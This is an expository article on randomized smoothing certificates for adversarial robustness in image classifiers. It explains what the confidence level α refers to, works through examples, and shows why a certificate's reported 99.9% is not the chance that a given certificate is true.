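# What the probability in a randomized smoothing certificate refers to: sampling noise or inputs

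## What is randomized smoothing, and how is a certificate computed?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It starts with any classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, and uses it to build a second classifier that decides by a vote over many noisy copies of the input. For each input, the method either returns a certificate, which consists of a class and a radius, or gives no answer. Because the votes come from random samples, a certificate can be false, and researchers conventionally limit the chance of that to 0.1%. This figure concerns the noise drawn for one input, but readers can easily mistake it for the rate at which the classifier fails in use.

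The changes at issue are adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses so that the classifier switches classes although a person would hardly notice the difference. The usual measure of their size is the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

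Most early defences trained a network against known attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker needs only one route that the defender overlooked. Certified defences instead rule out any change in the prediction from perturbations up to some size, whatever attack produces them. Some trace bounds through the network layer by layer, which gives guarantees free of sampling error but limits the choice of architecture and takes a great deal of computation for large models. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs from many runs.

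### The smoothed classifier

Call the ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. It maps an input x, a vector of numbers, to one of several classes. Now add to every coordinate of x an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This is the smoothing noise ε, and σ is a setting that the user fixes in advance. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under that noise:

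g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f(x + ε) equals the winning class, c_A. This probability is over the noise ε alone, because x is fixed and f is normally deterministic. Each input therefore has a definite p_A, though nobody knows its exact value.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A colour photograph from ImageNet, the standard test collection, commonly enters a network as 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 numbers. At σ = 0.5, the noise vector typically has a length of about 194, while the perturbations have a length of about 1. One interpretation Cohen and colleagues offer is that the large random changes drown out the small malicious ones. A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so they trained f on images with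 added Gaussian noise of the same σ.

### The robustness theorem

Suppose that, under the noise, f returns c_A with probability p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns c_A at every point x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design.

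In practice people rarely estimate p_B. The other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so no single one of them can have more, and because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive only when p_A is above 1/2. With two classes the shortcut costs nothing. With a thousand it can cost a good deal. If p_A is 0.6 and the runner-up has 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ and the short one 0.25σ; if p_A is 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.2, the full formula still gives 0.36σ and the short one gives nothing.

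The proof is short when there are only two classes. Fix a perturbation δ. One has to show that f still returns c_A more than half the time when the noise has its centre at x + δ instead of x. The only known fact about f is p_A, so imagine an opponent who may design f freely, subject to that one constraint, and who wants c_A to do as badly as possible at x + δ. The opponent has to assign to c_A a region that holds probability p_A under the noise around x, and will fill it with points that are likely under the noise around x and unlikely under the noise around x + δ. The ratio of the second Gaussian density to the first, at a point z, is exp(aδᵀz + b) for constants a > 0 and b. It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. So the opponent's best region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which is to say a half-space.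 (Statisticians will recognise the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions.)

The rest is arithmetic. For the half-space to hold probability p_A around x, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖₂ toward that boundary leaves c_A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and this exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for instance, a perturbation of length 0.3 can pull the probability of c_A down to 0.75 at worst, and it takes a length of 0.64 to bring it to 1/2.

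The theorem is tight in the sense that no larger radius can be proved from p_A alone, because the worst-case half-space is itself a valid classifier. If f is linear, R is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. A neural network is not a half-space, so its smoothed version may keep the same prediction at distances greater than R.

The theorem applies only to g, and f may well change its answer under a tiny perturbation of an input at which g has a large radius. The theorem also does not guarantee that c_A is the correct class. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input then has a certificate of radius 0.67σ by the formula above, but accuracy is poor. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input at which g changes class, so an input that an attacker has already altered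 can also have a certificate.

### From samples to a certificate

Computing p_A exactly would require integrating the Gaussian density over the part of a 150,528-dimensional space where the network predicts c_A, and nobody has a usable description of that region. But it is easy to run f on noisy copies of the input. Each run returns c_A with probability p_A, so the number of c_A predictions in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution. Cohen and colleagues built the procedure CERTIFY on this fact, and at their usual settings it works as follows.

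1. Draw 100 samples of noise, add each to x, run f on the results and count the classes.
2. Take the most frequent class as a guess at c_A.
3. Draw 100,000 fresh samples of noise, run f again, and count how often it returns the guessed class.
4. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p_low on the probability of the guessed class, at level α = 0.001.
5. If p_low is above 1/2, return the guessed class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

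The guarantee holds even if the second step guesses the wrong class. Any class other than c_A has a true probability of at most 1/2, so a valid lower bound on that probability cannot exceed 1/2, and CERTIFY abstains. Wrong guesses happen mostly at inputs where the vote is close. With two classes at 0.51 and 0.49, a batch of 100 fails to put the true leader first roughly four times in ten. The third step needs fresh samples because the class that led in the first batch may have led partly by luck, and reusing those votes would bias its estimated probability upward.

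The bound in the fourth step comes from a construction that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, writes the definition out. Let k be the count of the guessed class in n samples. Then

p_low = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α }.

The bound p_low is the lower limit of the values of p for which a count of k or more has probability greater than α. It can exceed the true probability only if the count falls in an upper tail of its true distribution that has probability at most α. Otherwise, the theorem applies with p_low in place of p_A, and the certificate is true. So for any one input, the probability that CERTIFY returns a false certificate, over the noise it draws for that input, is at most α.

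For most values of p, the chance that the bound exceeds p is below α, because a count out of n can take only n + 1 values and so gives only n + 1 possible bounds. Voráček randomizes the bound, which makes the error rate exactly α and the radii somewhat larger. The deterministic bound is still standard.

A companion procedure, PREDICT, returns only a class. It compares the counts of the two leading classes in a binomial test and abstains if the difference is not significant at level α. It can use far fewer samples than CERTIFY. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT with n = 100 in 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for CERTIFY.

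Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, and researchers have usually certified small subsets since then.

### A worked example, and a ceiling

If σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 samples fall in the guessed class, the observed share is 0.9. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A at α = 0.001 is about 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, and multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of about 0.63. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64, so allowing for sampling error reduces it by about 0.01. With 900 of 1,000 samples in the guessed class, the observed share would be the same, but the bound would drop to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

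Other counts, at the same settings, give these results:

| Samples in the guessed class, of 100,000 | Lower bound p_low | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | none (abstains) |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 95,000 | 0.948 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

In the first row, the class with 50.4% of the votes probably does have a majority, but the bound falls just short of 1/2. At these settings, the class would need roughly 50,500 votes for the bound to exceed 1/2.

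The last row is a ceiling. If all n samples agree, the lower bound is the value of p at which n agreements in a row have probability α, that is, pⁿ = α, or p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

which comes to about 3.81σ for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. It applies even if f returns the same class everywhere and g is robust without limit. More samples raise it very slowly: 10,000 samples allow 3.20σ, a million allow 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues put the price of a radius of 4σ at around 100,000 samples, which is a rounded figure; the formula asks for about 218,000.

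The ceiling explains why published curves of certified accuracy decline gradually and then drop abruptly to zero. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 0.75 and exactly 0 at radius 1. The classifier uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, so its ceiling is 0.80. The procedure could not have certified any image at radius 1, however robust the classifier was there.

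### Certified accuracy since 2019

Before the 2019 theorem, Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence under the name PixelDP, derived a radius from inequalities used in differential privacy, and trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Li and colleagues then obtained a larger radius with tools from information theory. Both radii were smaller than they could have been, and the 2019 theorem gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from what is known about p_A.

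Researchers compare methods by approximate certified accuracy: the share of test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with at least a given radius. This measure brings in the true labels, which a certificate by itself does not involve. The word "approximate" is there because a few of the certificates in the count may be false. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, at a time when no other certified defence had been shown to work on images of that size. They reached 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. (Their summary table credits the figure at radius 2 to σ = 0.5. With 100,000 samples the ceiling there is 1.91, so the entry is presumably a slip for σ = 1.0.)

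Each of these figures is for the σ that does best at that radius, and no single σ does best at every radius. For a given p_A, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. In the 2019 results, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of the images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.0.

Much of the progress since then has come from better base classifiers. Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier and treated the pair as f. The theorem still applies because it holds for any f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observed that errors in the denoiser's noise estimate slightly distort the images the classifier receives, and they retrained the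 classifier on the cases where these errors do the most harm. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network, without a separate denoiser, to give clean and noisy versions of an image the same internal representation. Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed model to set σ for each input.

| ImageNet results | Samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
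|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, best model | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% |
| Sun and colleagues, fixed σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per input | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% |

The 74% is the highest number in the table and also the least certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so its standard error is more than four points. Their two baselines from Carlini and colleagues scored 62% and 68% on the same test. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable because the networks differ. The off-the-shelf version of the Carlini method scores 61% at radius 0.5 in one of these papers, 62% in another and 64.4% in the third. A fair estimate for 2025 is between 60% and 75% at radius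 0.5, and between about half and two thirds at radius 1.

Choosing σ per input did not beat the fixed σ = 0.5 at either radius in the table. At the larger radius of 2, the adaptive classifier does better, certifying 17% of the images correctly, while the fixed one scores 0 because it cannot certify a radius that large. All of these results, from 2019 to 2025, use α = 0.001.

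## Which probabilities are involved, and what is each one over?

The 0.1% in these results is one of four probabilities that are easy to confuse, because papers rarely mark what is random in each. In the table, a subscript on P distinguishes them, where D is the data distribution, ε is smoothing noise, N is the number of noise samples CERTIFY draws for one input, and ω is some distribution of random perturbations around x.

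| Quantity | Written out | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability p_A | P_ε[f(x + ε) = c_A] | one draw of smoothing noise |
| Certification failure probability α | P_{ε₁,…,ε_N}[CERTIFY returns a false certificate at x] ≤ α | the N draws of noise |
| Share of inputs with some property | P_{x∼D}[x has the property] | the input |
| Probabilistic robustness | P_{x′∼ω}[f(x′) = f(x)] | a perturbation of the input |

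The top-class probability p_A is part of the definition of g, so drawing more samples brings the estimate p_low closer to p_A but doesn't change p_A itself. If p_A is 0.9, g returns c_A at x every time, rather than 90% of the time, because c_A has the majority. The 0.9 only determines how far from x the theorem can guarantee that majority.

The certification failure probability, α, exists only because p_A has to be estimated. Voráček describes it as the procedure's type-1 error, the probability of overestimating p_A and so claiming robustness that may not be there. The user chooses α. When the top class gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens the certified radius from about 0.632 to about 0.628, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet barely changes with α. α is not the rate at which the classifier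 fails, since changing it leaves the classifier unchanged.

A share of inputs depends on the property counted, which may be that g classifies x correctly, that g keeps the same prediction everywhere within r of x, or that CERTIFY returns a radius of at least r. These properties can hold for quite different sets of inputs. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which f returns −1 on an interval around 0 and 1 everywhere else, and the interval is just too short to contain half of the noise centered at 0. Then g returns 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change its prediction, yet the radius that the theorem certifies at 0 can be arbitrarily close to zero. An input without a certificate may therefore be perfectly robust.

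### The quantifiers in the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee for CERTIFY as their Proposition 2. With its quantifiers written out, it reads as follows. For every f, every σ, every input x and every choice of sample sizes,

P_{ε₁,…,ε_N}[CERTIFY returns a class c and a radius R, and g(x + δ) ≠ c for some δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R] ≤ α.

The input is fixed first, then CERTIFY draws the noise, and then the attacker chooses the perturbation δ. The attacker may see the noise before choosing, because the condition in the brackets covers every δ at once. If p_low does not exceed p_A, no perturbation shorter than R changes g's answer. Trying many perturbations against one certificate therefore does not raise the bound on its failure probability above α.

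The event in the brackets does not occur when the procedure abstains. A procedure that abstained on every input would therefore satisfy the proposition with α = 0, so the proposition does not imply that any particular share of inputs receives a certificate.

The common misreading is a different statement:

P_{x∼D}[g keeps its prediction everywhere within r of x] ≥ 1 − α.

Here the input is random, and the noise samples no longer appear. The radius r is also fixed in advance, whereas R in the proposition is an output that varies with the input.

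The proposition does not imply this second statement, as the notation Cohen and colleagues use for test sets shows. For test input i, let z_i be 1 if g returns the correct class everywhere within r of that input, and 0 otherwise. Let Y_i be 1 if CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r, and 0 otherwise. Once f, σ and the test set are fixed, z_i is fixed but unknown, while Y_i is still random because it depends on the noise. The proposition implies that if z_i = 0, then Y_i = 1 with probability at most α. This limits how often CERTIFY certifies an input that lacks the property, but it does not limit how many inputs lack it, which could be all of them.

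Neither the theorem nor α involves the data distribution D. The bound of 0.001 would still hold if one ran CERTIFY on television static instead of a photograph, or used an untrained network as f. D influences p_A and every share of inputs through the training of f and the choice of test images.

### A classifier with no robust inputs

α = 0.001 is compatible with total failure. For example, suppose a two-class linear classifier f on inputs of ImageNet size classifies every input correctly, but the inputs' distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2.

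Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half of its mass on that side, so g and f agree everywhere. The distance from an input to the boundary is exactly the radius within which g's prediction stays the same. No input is more than 0.2 from the boundary, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.25 can change every prediction.

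Suppose CERTIFY is run with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples. For the inputs farthest from the boundary, at distance 0.2, p_A is Φ(0.2/0.5), or 0.655, and CERTIFY typically returns a correct radius of about 0.19. It abstains on roughly 3% of inputs, those within about 0.006 of the boundary. To return a radius of 0.25, it would need about 69.6% of the votes for one class, which is about 27 standard errors above the expected share for even the farthest inputs. CERTIFY therefore satisfies Proposition 2, even though no input is robust at radius 0.25.

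If f returned the same class for every input, the share would be 100% at any radius, but the stated α would still be 0.001.

In real results, certified accuracy also varies with the radius while α stays fixed. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report approximate certified accuracies of 66% at radius 0, 43% at radius 0.5, 22% at radius 1 and 8% at radius 1.5.

### Smoothing without sampling error

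*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removes α altogether for perturbations measured in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values.

Their method scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and coarsens them. For each pixel i, it uses a splitting point s_i that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the noise and is at least 0.5 in the simplest version. If s_i is below 1, it splits the interval from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If s_i is 1 or more, the pixel's value becomes 1/2 and carries no information.

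When two images x and x′ are coarsened with the same splitting points, pixel i can come out differently only if s_i falls between x_i and x′_i, which has probability |x_i − x′_i|/2λ. Summing over all pixels shows that the coarsened images differ with probability at most ‖x − x′‖₁/2λ, so no class's vote share can change by more than that. The prediction therefore stays the same within an L1 radius of λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are now the vote shares of the two leading classes under this noise.

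The sum is valid even when the splitting points depend on one another, so Levine and Feizi derive all of them from a single random number by adding a fixed offset for each pixel. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so this number needs only 2λ × 255 values, or about 3,100 at the strongest noise they tested. They can run f for each value and count the votes exactly. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds at that noise level, compared with 13.44 seconds for an earlier randomized method with 100,000 samples.

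When p_A is computed by an exact count, there is no sampling error and α is zero. Even so, at an L1 radius of 4, equivalent to moving four colour values across their full range, the best classifier had a certified accuracy of only 36.5% on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 45.0% of the test images and classified the other 18.5% correctly but without a certificate at that radius.

The earlier randomized method reached 27% at the same radius with α = 0.001, but little of that gap comes from the false certificates that α allows. Levine and Feizi attribute most of their gain at high noise levels to the form of the noise, which makes the base classifier's task easier.

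Even with exact certificates, the 36.5% is an estimate of a probability over inputs. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that this makes the term "probabilistic robustness" ambiguous. It can refer to the probability that a random input and its label receive a certificate. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates that probability, though people usually regard it as a deterministic measure. The term can also refer to uncertainty about whether the property holds for a fixed input and label, which arises because the verification is incomplete. Exact counting reduces the uncertainty about a fixed input, but measuring how much inputs differ from one another still requires data about inputs.

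### A constant prediction may be wrong

The guarantee involves neither the true labels nor the data distribution. If the certified class is wrong, g is wrong everywhere within the radius.

Cohen and colleagues measured two kinds of error separately for PREDICT. They call a prediction accurate if it equals g(x), and correct if it equals the true label. Nobody can compute g(x) exactly, so they used the most common class among 100,000 samples in its place. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 10,000 samples per image, PREDICT was both accurate and correct on 69% of the images. It was accurate but incorrect on 30%, and it abstained on the remaining 1%. Inaccurate predictions were so rare that they rounded to zero. The errors on the 30% came from g itself, and α does not limit errors of that kind.

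Papers also differ on whether a robust prediction must be correct. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counts a perturbed input as an adversarial example if its predicted label differs from the prediction at x. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares the predicted label with the true label instead. If a scan is misclassified and the prediction stays the same at every nearby point, none of those points is an adversarial example under Zhao's definition, but all of them are under the 2026 paper's. A certificate follows Zhao's convention, so this scan could have a large certified radius and still count as a failure in approximate certified accuracy.

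### Random perturbations and worst-case ones

Probabilistic robustness measures how likely f is to give the same answer at x′ as at x when x′ is drawn at random from the neighbourhood of x, rather than whether f does so in the worst case. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this property, interprets the probability as the share of perturbations that preserve the label in an infinite series of independent draws.

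Probabilistic robustness resembles p_A, which is also the probability that f returns a particular class under random noise, but the two differ in their noise and purpose. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) follows the usual definition in assuming a distribution with no mass outside a small ball around x. Smoothing noise is not confined to such a ball and is usually far larger than the perturbations a certificate covers. Probabilistic robustness is an end result that describes f, whereas p_A is an intermediate quantity that the theorem uses to derive a worst-case guarantee for g. Zhao cites randomized smoothing as a method that draws random perturbations but does not measure probabilistic robustness, because its aim is to find a radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction.

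The linear classifier with every input within 0.2 of its boundary is robust to most random perturbations but not to worst-case ones. Suppose perturbations are drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 1 around each input. In 150,528 dimensions, a random perturbation has length close to 1, but its component perpendicular to the boundary is typically about 0.0026. Averaged over the inputs, 99.5% of these perturbations leave the prediction unchanged. A perturbation of length 0.25 aimed straight at the boundary changes the prediction for every input.

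The case for measuring the average is practical. *PRBench* points out that many applications only need the risk from adversarial examples to stay below some threshold. Zhao considers worst-case analysis suited to security and probabilistic robustness suited to reliability in benign settings. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) adds that adversarial examples seem to occupy regions of small volume, so a classifier trained against the worst case overcompensates for rare events. These are good reasons when the perturbations come from a camera sensor or the weather, but they don't apply to an attacker, who searches for those small regions.

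Work of this kind often combines several of the probabilities in the table. Robey and colleagues count an input as a failure if more than a tolerated share ρ of its perturbations lead to misclassification, and they minimise

P_{(x,y)∼D}[P_δ[f(x + δ) ≠ y] > ρ].

The inner probability is over perturbations and the outer one is over inputs. The inner one usually has to be estimated from samples, so a practical guarantee also needs an error level for the sampling, which plays the same role as α in CERTIFY. Mu and Lim object that three nested probabilities are hard to interpret. They propose a single average over inputs and perturbations together, which they call tower robustness.

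They also prove that deterministic certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on that average. If a certificate covers the whole neighbourhood of a correctly classified input, the classifier stays correct under every random perturbation within it. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Levine and Feizi's classifier must therefore return the right class with an average probability of at least 36.5% under random perturbations of L1 size below 4. A high average does not imply worst-case robustness. The linear classifier has an average of 99.5%, but none of its inputs is robust at a quarter of the distance.

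## Is a returned certificate 99.9% likely to be true?

We can't tell from α alone, because α limits how often CERTIFY returns a false certificate across all possible runs at an input, including those that abstain. Someone who already has a certificate wants to know how often certificates are false among the runs that return one, and that share can be much larger or smaller than α.

### Before and after the noise is drawn

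Cohen and colleagues word their guarantee in a particular order: with probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, then g keeps that class throughout the radius. Moving the "if" to the front produces a stronger claim, namely that if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, then with probability at least 1 − α g keeps that class. The original wording limits P(returned and false). The altered wording would limit

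P(false | returned) = P(returned and false) / P(returned).

The two probabilities are nearly equal at inputs where CERTIFY almost always returns a certificate, but they can differ widely where it almost always abstains, because the denominator is then small.

Suppose f returns one class with probability 0.5001 and another with probability 0.4999. CERTIFY uses a first batch of 100 samples to select a class, and it selects each about equally often. With 100,000 further samples and α = 0.001, it returns a certificate in about one run in a thousand. About 40% of those certificates name the wrong class, so they are false at any radius. CERTIFY therefore returns a false certificate of this kind in about 0.04% of all runs, well below the 0.1% that α allows.

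In the frequentist reading, probability is a rate over repeated runs, so the 99.9% is the method's success rate and not the probability that a particular certificate is true. Once CERTIFY has drawn its noise, the true p_A and the bound p_low are fixed, and p_low either exceeds p_A or does not. Voráček writes of smoothing that confidence intervals "provide no guarantees post-hoc for any individual estimation".

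Cohen and colleagues slip from one reading to the other in an appendix, where they write that each certification behind their accuracy figures is wrong with some probability below α.

### How common could false certificates be?

A certificate is false at a radius r, fixed in advance, if CERTIFY returns a radius of at least r but g changes its prediction within r. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are truly robust at r, and CERTIFY certifies all 100. Each of the other 9,900 inputs has at most a 0.001 chance of receiving a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 9.9. About 9% of the certificates (9.9 out of 109.9) could then be false, even though every run used α = 0.001.

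With only 10 robust inputs, the same calculation gives 50%. If no inputs are robust, as with the linear classifier whose inputs all lie within 0.2 of the boundary, any certificate at radius 0.25 would be false. Similarly, in medical screening, most positive results for a rare disease can be false even if the test seldom errs.

In practice nobody knows how many inputs are truly robust, but the share that CERTIFY certifies is observable. For an input drawn from the data distribution,

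P(false at r | certified at r) ≤ α / P(certified at r).

In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.2%. At radius 3.0 it was 12% (60 of 500 images), which gives a bound of 0.83%. The result is 0.73% if exactly 12% of inputs are robust at that radius and only the other 88% can contribute errors, as in the example with 10,000 inputs. The 12% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and if the true share were 9%, the bound would be 1.1%.

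So even for the largest radius in those results, about one certificate in a hundred is false in the worst case. This rate is higher than the one in a thousand that one might expect from α, and it rises as certificates become rarer.

### Most errors lie just below the threshold

Hardly any input without the property has the full chance α of passing that these bounds assume for all such inputs. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the theorem requires a p_A of at least Φ(1), or about 0.8413. To return that radius from 100,000 samples, CERTIFY needs about 84,490 votes for one class. An input with p_A = 0.83 will get about 83,000 votes, which is more than 12 standard errors too few.

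| True p_A | Radius that p_A justifies | Chance that CERTIFY returns a radius of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8300 | 0.477 | below 10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.8393 | 0.496 | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| 0.8403 | 0.498 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.8413 | 0.500 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.8449 | 0.507 | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.8500 | 0.518 | all but about 3 in a million |

Only an input almost exactly at the threshold has a chance close to α of receiving a false certificate. For 9% of certificates to be false, all 9,900 non-robust inputs would therefore need to have a p_A within a tiny fraction of a percentage point below 0.8413.

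The answer is very different if the inputs' values of p_A are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. CERTIFY then returns a radius of at least 0.5 for about 31% of them, and the bound α / P(certified) is 0.32%. But if we average the inputs' actual chances of being certified with too low a p_A, only about 2 in a million of the returned certificates are for inputs below the required threshold. About 97% of these certificates are for inputs whose p_A is within 0.001 of the threshold.

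Voráček also discusses the opposite error, in which a robust input fails to get its certificate. At the usual 100,000 samples, the probability of this error is exponentially small unless p_A is near the threshold. If the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the error probability is about 2 in a billion with only 1,000 samples.

An attacker who chooses the inputs and can run f can undo this advantage by estimating p_A and searching for inputs where it is just below the threshold. CERTIFY would still certify at most about one in a thousand of these inputs at radius r, but p_A would be too low to justify any of those certificates.

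The clustering also helps only when the radius is fixed in advance, as in a table of certified accuracy. The radius R that CERTIFY returns for a particular input depends on the votes, so the relevant threshold is the input's own p_A. The bound p_low exceeds p_A in roughly one run in a thousand, whether p_A is 0.6 or 0.9, but usually by a tiny amount. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the runs that overestimate p_A overstate the radius of 0.64 by less than 0.001 on average.

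### An overestimate does not always make a certificate false

A certificate can be false only if p_A was overestimated, but an overestimate can still give a true certificate, because g may be robust beyond the radius that p_A justifies.

A two-class linear classifier has no such slack because its radius is exact, so any overestimate of p_A gives a false certificate. By contrast, in the one-dimensional example of Cohen and colleagues, g never changes its prediction, so any certificate that names g's class is true, even if the estimate of p_A from the votes is far too high.

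With more than two classes, the shortcut of setting p_B to 1 − p_A makes the certificate even more conservative. At an input with p_A = 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.1, CERTIFY would return a larger radius than the full formula supports only if p_low exceeded about 0.78, which practically never happens with 100,000 samples. Such cases may be uncommon. Cohen and colleagues observed that votes that miss the top class tend to go to a single runner-up, and the shortcut then loses little.

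Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that CERTIFY had certified correctly at some radius R, they searched for a perturbation that changed g's prediction. They succeeded on 17% of the images when the perturbation could be as long as 1.5R, and on 53% at 2R. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often, but the results suggest that g often keeps its prediction well past R. In those cases, an overestimate that lengthens R by a fraction of a percent would not make the certificate false. False certificates are therefore probably much rarer than overestimates, though these results don't measure how much rarer.

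### How close does the error rate come to α?

The Clopper–Pearson bound is itself conservative. For most values of p, its coverage (the probability that the bound does not exceed p) is above 1 − α.

Voráček works through a case with two samples and α = 0.05. The lower bound is 0 if neither sample falls in the class, 0.025 if one does and 0.224 if both do. If p = 0.1, only the bound of 0.224 is too high. Both samples fall in the class with probability 0.01, so the coverage is 99% instead of 95%. For any p above 0.224, the coverage is 100% because the bound never exceeds p.

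The randomized version removes the excess with one extra random number W, uniform between 0 and 1. For a count of k, the new bound is

inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) > α }.

At W = 1 this is the standard bound, and smaller values of W give higher bounds. Take p = 0.5 in the example with two samples. The new bound exceeds p only if both samples fall in the class, which has probability 0.25, and W is at most 0.2, which has probability 0.2. Both happen with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the coverage is exactly 95%. Voráček proves that the coverage is exact for every p and n, and that no other interval with the promised coverage excludes values below the true p more often.

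This construction also separates the two readings of α. At p = 0.5, the error rate is 5% before W is drawn. Once W is known, the error rate is 25% if W is 0.1, for example, and zero if W is 0.7. The 5% is an average over W, so it is not the error rate for either of these values.

At the sample sizes that CERTIFY uses, the standard bound is only slightly conservative in the middle of the range. With 100,000 samples and p_A near 0.84, its error rate lies between 0.097% and 0.1%. It is more conservative at the top of the range, where it can never overestimate a p_A above 0.99993. With 100 samples, that limit drops to 0.93. In *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, Liang (2025) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 for a procedure that places Clopper–Pearson bounds on the two leading classes. The procedure was conservative at small sample sizes, but its results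 converged with those of a tighter method as the number of samples increased.

### What a posterior probability would need

To say how probable it is that p_A lies below p_low, given the votes, one needs a prior: a distribution of p_A across the inputs one expects to meet. If its density is h(p), Bayes's rule makes the density after k votes out of n proportional to

h(p) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A flat prior, in which every value of p is equally likely, gives the posterior distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short codes for recognising altered copies of an image), writes the Clopper–Pearson bound as the α-quantile of a similar distribution, Beta(k, n − k + 1). With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the two distributions are almost identical. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that CERTIFY has overestimated p_A is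 therefore about 0.1%, so the popular reading of α is numerically right.

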